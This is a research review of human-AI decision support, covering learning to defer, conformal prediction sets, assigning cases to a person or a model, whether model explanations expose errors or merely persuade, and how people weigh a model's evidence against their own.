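Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued in *Predict Responsibly* that a model should not hand over a case just because it is uncertain, since the person might do even worse. In their example, a model that often misses melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases if the doctor misses them more often. They proposed replacing the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the person's actual errors, and called this learning to defer.

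Let *s* be 1 if the system gives a case to the person and 0 if the model decides it. Let each party's error be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training then tries to minimise the average, over all cases, of

(1 − *s*) × (model's error) + *s* × (person's error).

When each case is assigned to either the person or the model, only the error of whichever one decides it counts. Mozannar and Sontag show that the best rule gives a case to the person when they are at least as likely as the model to be right. Li and Steyvers recommend the same comparison to a person choosing between two answers, but here the system makes the comparison, so people don't have to know their own accuracy.

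An example with invented figures shows how this can improve on a confidence threshold. A bank has 100 applicants of each of four kinds, and the model's confidence scores match its accuracy.

| Applicants (invented figures) | Model right | Loan officer right |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried, with a long credit history | 95 | 85 |
| Owners of local businesses | 80 | 90 |
| No credit history | 65 | 55 |
| Recent change of job | 60 | 75 |

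With a threshold, the bank can get at most 315 of the 400 decisions right. If the threshold is low enough for the model to decide on applicants with no credit history, the model also decides on the business owners, whose applications the officer judges more accurately. Assigning each group to the officer or the model, whichever is more accurate for that group, gives 95 + 90 + 65 + 75 = 325 right decisions.

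The system has to assign each decision using only the information the model has. It can learn that officers are good at judging local businesses, but it has no record that this officer visited this applicant's shop yesterday and found it closed. If it assigns the case to the model, the decision will not take that visit into account.

Mozannar and Sontag jointly train the part of the system that predicts and the part that hands cases to a person. To see why, suppose a model can draw only a straight line between "yes" and "no" cases. The larger of two groups needs a more complicated boundary, but an expert classifies that group perfectly. A model trained on everyone will probably draw a line that suits neither group. It would do better to fit only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A system that trains the model first and compares confidence afterwards can't do this,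 because the model has already been fitted to both groups.

Training a model to minimise its error count directly is very hard, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which way to improve. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. For each past case, training raises the probability of the true answer, and also the probability of handing over if the expert was right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same rule as minimising errors directly.

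Neither paper tested how people behave when a system assigns them cases. Madras and colleagues added simulated decision-makers to existing data because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag relied largely on synthetic experts.

### Narrowing the options

A model can also rule out some answers and leave the person to choose among the rest, which are called a prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, build these sets with conformal prediction. To make sets that contain the true answer about 90% of the time, the designer finds a cutoff that the model's probability for the true answer reached in at least 90% of past cases. If the cutoff is 12%, the set for each new case contains every answer to which the model gives at least 12%. A photograph scored at 50% dog, 30% cat, 15% bear and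 5% car would leave the person to choose among dog, cat and bear.

Smaller sets of possible answers make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often. To find the best size, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez test different sizes with real people. They speed up the search by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. This lets them learn about several sizes from one answer.

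In their experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about photographs. Some had to choose an answer from the set, while others could also choose one outside it. Those restricted to the set were more accurate, even though they were certain to be wrong whenever it left out the true answer. The others evidently went outside the set at the wrong times often enough to lose more accuracy than they gained.

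Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to a series of decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, an AI agent scored the burning tiles, and players could select only those with scores close enough to the best one. These players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone. The agent was much better than unaided people, so the fact that supported players slightly outscored it is a sign that they contributed something it lacked. But the experiment had no group that received ordinary advice, so it doesn't show that narrowing the options works better than recommending one.

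Restricting people's choices to a prediction set also harms some decisions. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that someone who would have been right alone may be wrong because the set excludes their answer. Their method lets a designer cap how often this happens, but they found that reducing this harm can reduce average accuracy. Making the sets optional removes the restriction, but people must then judge when to follow the model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use an optional set is itself unclear.

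When a decision has only two possible answers, a prediction set either contains both and leaves the decision to the person, or contains one and automates the decision.

### Assignment against advice

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of assignment with advice. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Unlike the model, they could search the web. The researchers calibrated the model's probabilities using the true answers.

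In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the model's probability that each statement was true. People were less accurate than the model when that probability was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate when it was in between. At 50%, where the model is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design assignment rules, registered them in advance, and tested them that September. About 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The researchers combined people's results with the model's known accuracy on the statements it decided.

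| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the model's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| Model | 73.3% |
| Model when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| Model when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The best assignment rule beat advice by 2.6 percentage points and full automation by 1.6, and both differences were statistically significant. Advice improved people's decisions, but copying the model every time would have improved them more.

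Showing people the model's probability for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A probability near 50% contains little information. Almost all the benefit came from deciding who should handle each statement. Assignment also cut the average time people spent per statement to 20 seconds, counting automated ones as zero, from 45 when they decided everything with advice.

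The assignment rule lost very little accuracy by ignoring people's opinions about the statements the model decided. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an algorithm that combined the model's probability with people's judgments on every statement, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The loss could be much larger if a doctor or loan officer knows something decisive about a case in which the model is confident.

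Evidence from experts is less direct. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with radiologists and concluded that the best design gives cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. They calculated that design from the results and did not test it on a new group. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also calculated from their results, without testing it on a new group, that a rule would have raised accuracy on visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%.

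The radiology paper's conclusion holds only if people's mistakes in using a model's advice cannot be corrected. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring suggested training people to reason better about probabilities, or building models that focus on information people are not already using. If either worked, there would be less reason to assign each decision to the person or the model alone.

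### What a better model would change

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated how their fact-checking rule would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol (a 2026 model) and web search. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
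| Best assignment rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

These are predictions for a sample of 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the experimental results. The assignment rule's advantage over advice grows from 1.6 to 3.7 points, while its advantage over full automation nearly disappears. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but on most of these they would be barely better than the model.

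Even that small contribution is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### Finding out who is better at what

The most practical objection is that an assignment rule needs evidence of how accurate people are. Learning to defer requires past cases that include the model's inputs, a person's decision and the true outcome, but a bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a minimum human effort needed to automate safely while meeting experts' standards, so better algorithms cannot remove the need for human effort altogether.

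Madras and colleagues reply that the data need not come from the person who will use the system, because different people tend to make similar mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues' results partly support this. They estimated that tailoring the rule to differences between participants would not improve accuracy much.

The data have to come from people working under similar conditions. Agarwal and colleagues would have expected 61% accuracy on the statements the model rated least likely to be true if they had relied on records of people working without the model. Participants who saw that rating were right 73% of the time. A hospital could not safely use its doctors' unaided accuracy to predict how well they would do with a model's advice.

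A rule can also become outdated. The text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained was far less accurate on new web pages than in testing, so a threshold based on the test would have automated far too much of the new material. The danger is greater than when the model only advises a person, because nobody checks the automated cases. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the model as conditions slowly change, but this requires new cases with known outcomes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites some of the methods researchers are developing to handle missing expert decisions and changing conditions.

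### People who see only the hard cases

Assigning some decisions to a model changes the person's job. A radiologist who no longer sees routine scans gets less practice at recognising what is normal, and may gradually become worse at reading the difficult scans still assigned to them.

The fact-checking experiment is too short to test this, since participants judged only eight statements under each rule. It does show that assigning some cases to the model changes the mix left to people. About 65% of all statements were true, compared with only 57% of those left to people when they worked without the model's probability. Agarwal and colleagues told participants the 57% figure. People who don't know that the mix has changed may still expect 65%, and a rule based on their past accuracy would then overestimate how accurate they are.

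One remedy is to give people some of the cases that the model would normally decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's model would normally decide 600 of every 1,000 applications, and the bank gives 60 of those to a loan officer instead. If the officer is right in 80% of them and the model would have been right in 90%, the bank makes six more errors per 1,000 applications. But the officer keeps some practice with ordinary applications, and the bank can compare the two on the same cases. If the model's accuracy fell to 70%, it would be wrong on about 18 of the 60 instead of 6, which the bank would probably notice once it knew the outcomes.

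### Who answers for the decision

A more accurate rule may still be unacceptable if nobody can correct its mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess creditworthiness and those used in many medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it automatically, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

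Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

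The Article does not generally require a person to make every decision, so it does not obviously forbid selective automation. But someone must be able to step in, which is difficult if they never see the automated cases. A bank could let staff reopen any automated decision, or review those that applicants challenge. The rule is stricter for identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

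An organisation might have a person make every final decision, either for legal safety or because it thinks people are owed a human decision. In the fact-checking experiment, this would have lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%. The predicted drop is larger with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.7 percentage points, because people would have more chances to overrule the model when it was right.

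## Whether explanations expose errors or only persuade

An explanation helps people catch a model's errors only if it makes them less willing to accept wrong predictions relative to right ones. If it makes them more willing to accept both by the same amount, it has persuaded them without helping them tell the two apart.

Joint accuracy can rise whether explanations expose errors or only persuade. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation in a yes-or-no task makes people accept an extra 15% of the model's right predictions and an extra 15% of its wrong ones. If the model is right in 87 of 100 cases, people gain about 13 right answers and lose about 2, a net gain of 11. If it is right in only 55 of 100, they gain about 8 and lose about 7. With a very accurate model, an explanation that only persuades can therefore make people seem better at judging predictions.

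### Gains from following a better model

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports one of the best-known early experiments, in which a model was far more accurate than crowdworkers at telling genuine hotel reviews from fakes that other crowdworkers had written. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. The model was a simple classifier that added up weights for the words in a review, and its explanation highlighted the ten words with the largest weights.

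| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Highlighting the words raised accuracy by more than ten points over showing the prediction alone. Telling people that the model was about 87% accurate raised it slightly more, although that statement doesn't explain how to identify a fake.

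People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews. Based on the accuracy figures, they agreed with about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had agreed with a random 78.7% of predictions, their accuracy would have been about 71%. Telling correct predictions from incorrect ones therefore raised their accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

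Lai and Tan also tried highlighting words at random, which raised agreement with the model to 73.4%. The group that saw only the prediction must have agreed about 65% of the time, judging by that group's accuracy. So more than half of the increase in agreement came from highlights that carried no information. People followed the model more even when they were falsely told it was 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

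The real highlights contained some useful information. They raised agreement with the model more than the random ones did, and they lifted people's accuracy slightly above chance even when the screen did not show the prediction. One participant noticed that the fake review in the training examples often used "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern.

An explanation may fail because it misdescribes the model. A transparent model rules out this cause, because people can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) varied whether people could see inside a model and how many features it used. They measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far people departed from that output, and whether they detected the model's errors.

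In that study, people misjudged property prices by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, while the model alone was off by $200,000. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports these figures in a review of earlier work, along with results from six other tests of explanations, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to judging the fat content of meals. In all seven, people did better with the model than alone but worse than the model by itself.

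*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) cites the property study as evidence that explanations can make decisions worse. In the paper's own experiment, 300 people used either census records to guess incomes or criminal records to guess whether defendants had reoffended. A third worked alone, a third saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and an if-then rule explaining it. The rule listed the few facts about the person that were enough to determine the prediction, regardless of the other facts.

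The income model was right about 84% of the time, and seeing its predictions made people more accurate. Adding the rule made no significant further difference (p = .28). The reoffending model was right only 69% of the time. People alone were right 64% of the time, and neither the model's predictions nor its rules significantly improved their accuracy. People could somewhat tell right predictions from wrong ones, but the rules did not significantly change this.

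Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people per group, whose scores probably varied by about nine points, so they could easily have missed a gain of less than five points. But this kind of rule may not help much, because it describes when the model would make the same prediction again, and a model can apply a rule consistently and still be wrong.

### When people are as accurate as the model

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, describes a test designed so that people could not do well just by following a better model. The test used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers picked reviews on which the model was right 84% of the time, because people in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. On the LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%.

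Participants in each assisted group, about 100 per task, saw the model's prediction and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted phrases supporting either the predicted answer alone or both possible answers, with a different colour for each. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had adapted from a preparation book or written in the same style.

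On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's prediction and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted answer. None of the explanations significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. These results are much better evidence than those from the nine-person explanation group in the 2020 income study. Accuracy on the beer reviews varied by only five or six points between people, so the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over two points.

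On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects mostly cancelled out. Competent people already accept most right predictions, so further persuasion can increase their acceptance of wrong predictions more than of right ones.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, highlights for the predicted answer improved people's accuracy by 5% over the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who then learned to distrust the model. But in the same paper they describe the model's errors on book reviews as unusually similar to people's, which is hard to reconcile with that account.

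The explanations also had little room to help, because most of the model's errors already had low confidence scores. The model was wrong on eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those eight were among the 25 with the lowest scores. Even without explanations, a user who took more care with low scores would have had a good chance of catching nearly every error. Every assisted group saw the scores, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations would have helped on their own.

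Bansal and colleagues tried to make explanations less persuasive by explaining only the predicted answer when the model was confident and both leading answers when it was not. People became less likely to agree with low-confidence predictions, but joint decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts a prediction still has to work out the right answer, and this design did not warn people about errors the model made with high confidence.

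### Opposite results on pictures and words

Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations from a language model seemed persuasive in one task and useful in another. They ran three studies with science and engineering students, who were paid for each correct answer.

Two of the studies used visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver infers the pattern and chooses the missing panel from eight options. In one study, 27 students answered up to 16 puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing an explanation.

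| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

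Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote some of the explanations in that study. The others were heatmaps of the image regions that most affected the answer of DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. The accuracy and confidence figures combine the results for both kinds.

The next study divided 100 other students into groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone and scored 24.6%. The other four groups saw the model's prediction, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the model gave to each of the eight options. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles so that six predictions were right and four were wrong. The four assisted groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

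The third study used ten LSAT questions and 80 students, again in groups of 20 with six right predictions and four wrong ones. This time GPT-5 supplied the predictions, the probabilities and one set of explanations. Another group read the human-written explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues. The table shows how often students followed right predictions, their error recovery and their accuracy.

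| Task and support | Followed right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

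On the visual puzzles, students who read explanations followed more right predictions than those who saw probabilities, but recovered from fewer than half as many wrong ones. This is the pattern we would expect if the explanations only persuaded. On the LSAT questions, GPT-5's explanations helped students follow more right predictions and recover from more wrong ones than the prediction alone did, and students scored above the model's 60%. Explanations that only persuaded students could not have helped them recover from more errors.

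The evidence for persuasion on the visual puzzles is weak. Error recovery did not differ significantly across the four assisted groups (p = .055). Each group's rate comes from 80 decisions, since 20 students each saw four wrong predictions. With only four decisions per student, chance alone would make individual rates vary by about 22 points. Even a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 20 points.

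The groups also saw predictions from different models, Claude for the students who read explanations and DCNet for those who saw probabilities. Cohen and colleagues needed six right and four wrong predictions from each model, so the puzzles may have differed too. Claude's errors may simply have been harder to spot. The eight probabilities also showed which answer DCNet ranked second, which could have helped students who rejected its top answer.

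The LSAT result is stronger because GPT-5 supplied the predictions for every group and the gap in accuracy was large. Students were more accurate with GPT-5's explanations than with each of the other three kinds of support (p < .001 for each comparison). But the comparison with probabilities was not a fair test of confidence scores, since GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. No group answered the LSAT questions alone, so it is unknown whether the students did better with support than they would have without it. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which suggests that one of them is a copying error.

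The prompt may explain much of the benefit. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for one or two sentences on every answer option and showed students the unedited output, so when GPT-5 chose the wrong option, its comments on the right one could still have helped a student find it. The human-written explanations came from a set that included an argument for every wrong option, so students who saw a wrong prediction would have read an argument for it. For the visual puzzles, Claude was prompted to explain only the option it chose as best.

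### Can the user check the answer?

Results like these might make sense if, as Fok and Weld argue, an explanation is useful only when it lets people verify the prediction. The two researchers compare this with problems in computing where a solution takes very long to find but little time to check. The same kind of explanation may allow verification in one task but not in another:

- **Factual question:** A model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader needs nothing else.
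- **Film review:** A model judges a review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The praise is genuine, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss this.

An accurate explanation can still leave a person with most of the work of making a decision. Suppose someone has to decide which of three exits from a maze is closest. Fok and Weld conjectured that showing them a path to one exit wouldn't help much, because they would still have to find the other two, but that showing them paths to all three would let them compare. An argument for one LSAT option is like the single path, while GPT-5's comments on every option are like the paths to all three exits.

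Verification can make even a poor model useful. In another of their examples, a model picks the right label for an image from 1,000 options only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% by accepting the model's correct answers and solving the other cases themselves. Persuading that person to trust the model more would lower their accuracy, to 10% if they always accepted its answer.

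To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. This happened in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three it also happened when people saw only predictions and confidence scores.

This pattern is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an earlier paper that Fok and Weld both co-authored, listed it among the studies where people with the model did not outperform the model alone.

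Some results also fit the theory poorly. In the small income study by Chen and colleagues, people who used similar past cases outperformed both unaided people and the model, even though one person's income cannot prove what a similar person earns. In the visual puzzles, explanations failed to help even though they seemed checkable. For example, a reader told that each row adds one shape can count the shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into pictures takes too much effort. That may be true, but if we classify an explanation as uncheckable because it failed to help, the theory cannot be wrong.

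The claim is more plausible if verification is a matter of degree. Even a partial check can help if it saves enough work, as the cost-benefit account of overreliance also predicts. But if the outcome partly depends on future events, as reoffending does, no explanation could let a person fully verify the prediction.

Fok and Weld argue, controversially, that for a single decision an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it describes the way the model reached its answer) matters less than its verifiability. If a model guessed an answer and then produced a valid proof of it, the proof would be just as useful to someone checking the answer. Sun (2026) warns in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. That danger is greatest when people can't check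 the answer, because they then have to judge it by the model's apparent reasons.

### Explaining doubts and citing evidence

Sun also co-authored an experiment on explanations of why a model is uncertain. For example, a language model that has read two conflicting documents might point out the sentences that disagree. In principle, such an explanation combines the warning in a low confidence score with something the user can check.

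In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and a certainty figure, and could open the two documents it had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

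| Explanation | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

All three groups were much more willing to accept right verdicts than wrong ones, and the explanations did not significantly change this. People who read reasons for the verdict accepted slightly more verdicts, both right and wrong, and people who read reasons for uncertainty accepted slightly fewer, but both differences could be due to chance.

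Explanations of uncertainty had little chance to help in this study, because Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the model was as likely to be right with low certainty as with high certainty. Even a perfect explanation of the model's uncertainty would not have identified which verdicts were wrong. People still accepted more of the verdicts with high certainty (62.6%) than of those with low certainty (46.5%). Explaining uncertainty might have worked better with a model that was less certain when it was wrong.

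The explanations could also be confusing. One claim, which the model correctly judged false, was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The headline of the model's first document denied that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" that much energy. The explanation cited this headline as a reason for more certainty, then cited a fragment of it as a reason for less, because the fragment on its own resembled the claim. Someone who read only the explanation, without opening the document to see the mistake, might have thought the evidence was mixed.

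About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Placing the documents on the same screen probably made checking easier, although the researchers had also changed the task to focus people on whether the verdict was reliable.

Explanations partly replaced this reading. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Reading less did not measurably harm people's decisions in this experiment, but it could do more harm where the explanation misrepresents a document and the reader has no reason to suspect it.

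Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of people's own knowledge. Warren and colleagues think the documents allowed people to recognise wrong verdicts, and participants reported using them more than anything else. People who rejected a verdict did not have to supply the right answer, which makes the task easier than error recovery.

An explanation can present evidence to the reader by citing it. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, the clues in the question were evidence that players could check. The researchers measured 57 features of each system's written rationale. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the system's answer was right, and how well it predicted whether the players chose that answer.

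Signs that the system had understood the question predicted right answers with 76% accuracy, but only grounding in evidence ranked among the six best predictors of both. In one match, one system gave the team's own answer 95% confidence, but the team switched to another system's answer, which had 80% confidence. The second system's rationale had cited the text of the question, and its answer was right.

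Citing evidence is therefore promising, but a designer could also misuse it. Since players were drawn to quotations, adding more would probably make people accept more answers, whether or not the quotations supported those answers. The tournaments also provide only correlational evidence that citations help. When players revised their answers, they appeared to rely on rationales in only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the two systems.

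### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments separates the information in an explanation from its persuasive effect while also measuring how easily people can check it. Lai and Tan's random highlights suggest how to do the first part. A further experiment could extend the idea to written explanations:

1. Show each prediction and its explanation to a separate group of people, and record how quickly and accurately they can tell whether the prediction is right. Do the same with the prediction alone. The improvement measures how much the explanation helps with checking, before anyone knows how it affects joint decisions.
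2. Give new participants the same cases and predictions, with calibrated confidence scores throughout. Some see no explanation, some see the real one, and some see a placebo that is equally long and fluent but contains nothing they can check.
3. Have everyone answer before seeing the prediction. Then record separately how often they accept right predictions, accept wrong ones, and replace wrong ones with the correct answer.

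The difference between the placebo and no explanation would measure persuasion, and the difference between the real explanation and the placebo would measure the value of its content. If Fok and Weld are right, the real explanation should reduce acceptance of wrong predictions relative to right ones, especially where it had helped the separate group with checking. If even the explanations that helped with checking work no better than the placebo, their theory fails. If explanations that don't help with checking still expose errors, people must be using some other clue.

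Half of the real explanations should assess every possible answer, and half should argue only for the model's choice. This would test whether GPT-5's comments on the other options were what helped the LSAT students. One model should supply all the predictions, and its errors should be representative of those it normally makes, because errors that researchers select may be unusually easy or hard to detect.

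The experiment would need far more than 20 people per group. If each person saw eight wrong predictions and accepted about half of them, comparing two groups of 100 would give at best an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about seven percentage points. Because people differ in how readily they accept advice, the groups would need to be larger than that. Testing whether an explanation changes the gap in acceptance between right and wrong predictions, and whether that change depends on how easily people can check the explanation, would take still more participants.

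## How people weigh a model's answer against their own

A person who receives a good prediction, with an accurate confidence score or a useful explanation, still has to combine it with what they already think. They can give the prediction too little or too much weight, or forget that the model may have reached its answer from the same evidence they used.

Suppose 1% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. A doctor sees a blood-test result that is 15 times as likely in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. That raises the odds to 15 to 99, or a chance of 13%. A model then warns that the patient has the disease, and its warnings are also 15 times as likely for patients who have it. If the model relied on a scan that gives separate evidence, the doctor should multiply the odds by 15 again, which gives 225 to 99, or 69%. If it relied on the same blood test,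 its warning adds nothing, and the chance is still 13%. A doctor who estimates 69% in the second case has counted one test twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* treats the benefit of advice as the gain a perfect user would get from the model's information, minus a penalty for the mistakes the actual user makes with it. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the gain.

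### Evidence, overlap and trust

Kong and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common. They measure each party's evidence by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". A positive value means the evidence favours "yes", a negative value means it favours "no", and zero means it is useless.

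With logarithms, people can add where the doctor had to multiply. Someone who is 65% sure of "yes" has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.62, and a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 75% has one of 1.10. If their evidence is independent, the total is 1.72, which corresponds to an 85% probability of "yes". If the model instead assigns "no" a probability of 75%, the total is 0.62 − 1.10 = −0.48, and the person should switch to "no".

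The formula also needs three facts about the pair:

- The overlap coefficient is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has.
- Awareness is how much of that overlap the person takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- Trust is a weight by which the person multiplies the model's evidence. At 1 they give it full weight, and below 1 they discount it.

Trust in this sense means only how much the advice changes a person's decision, so it is narrower than the attitude Lee and See described.

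Each party also has a capability, *H* for the person and *A* for the model. Either one alone is right with probability Φ(√(capability ÷ 2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who is right 65% of the time has *H* = 0.297, and a model that is right 75% of the time has *A* = 0.910. If the person ignores an overlap of *λ* and gives the model's evidence a weight of *β*, joint accuracy is Φ(*r*), where

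*r* = (*H* + *βA*) ÷ √(2(*H* + *β*²*A* + 2*βλA*)).

The last term under the square root is the penalty for double-counting. It grows with the overlap, while the numerator stays the same.

If the person's evidence and the model's don't overlap and both get full weight, *r* is 1.207 ÷ √2.414 = 0.777, and the pair is right 78.1% of the time. If the person already has 30% of the model's evidence, *r* falls to 1.207 ÷ √3.505 = 0.645, and the pair is right 74.0% of the time. The table also includes a person who gives the model's evidence only 0.285 of its full weight, a figure from real data described below.

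| How a 65% person uses a 75% model (calculated from the formula) | No overlap | 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores overlap, full weight on the model | 78.1% | 74.0% |
| Ignores overlap, weight of 0.285 on the model | 74.1% | 70.6% |
| Ideal weights | 78.1% | 75.0% |

This model has about three times as much evidence as the person, so an overlap of 30% of the model's evidence covers 92% of the person's, leaving the person almost nothing to add. The ideal weights are 0.97 on the model's evidence and 0.11 on the person's, and even then the pair barely improves on the model alone. A person who gives both full weight does worse than one who copies the model's answer.

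In this example, discounting the model does more harm than double-counting. With 30% overlap, double-counting alone loses one point, and discounting the model as well loses another three and a half.

### When to show the model at all

Kong and colleagues divide the possible situations for people who ignore overlap into three regions. In the complementarity region, the pair is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. The model alone is most accurate in the automation region, and the person alone is most accurate in the impairment region.

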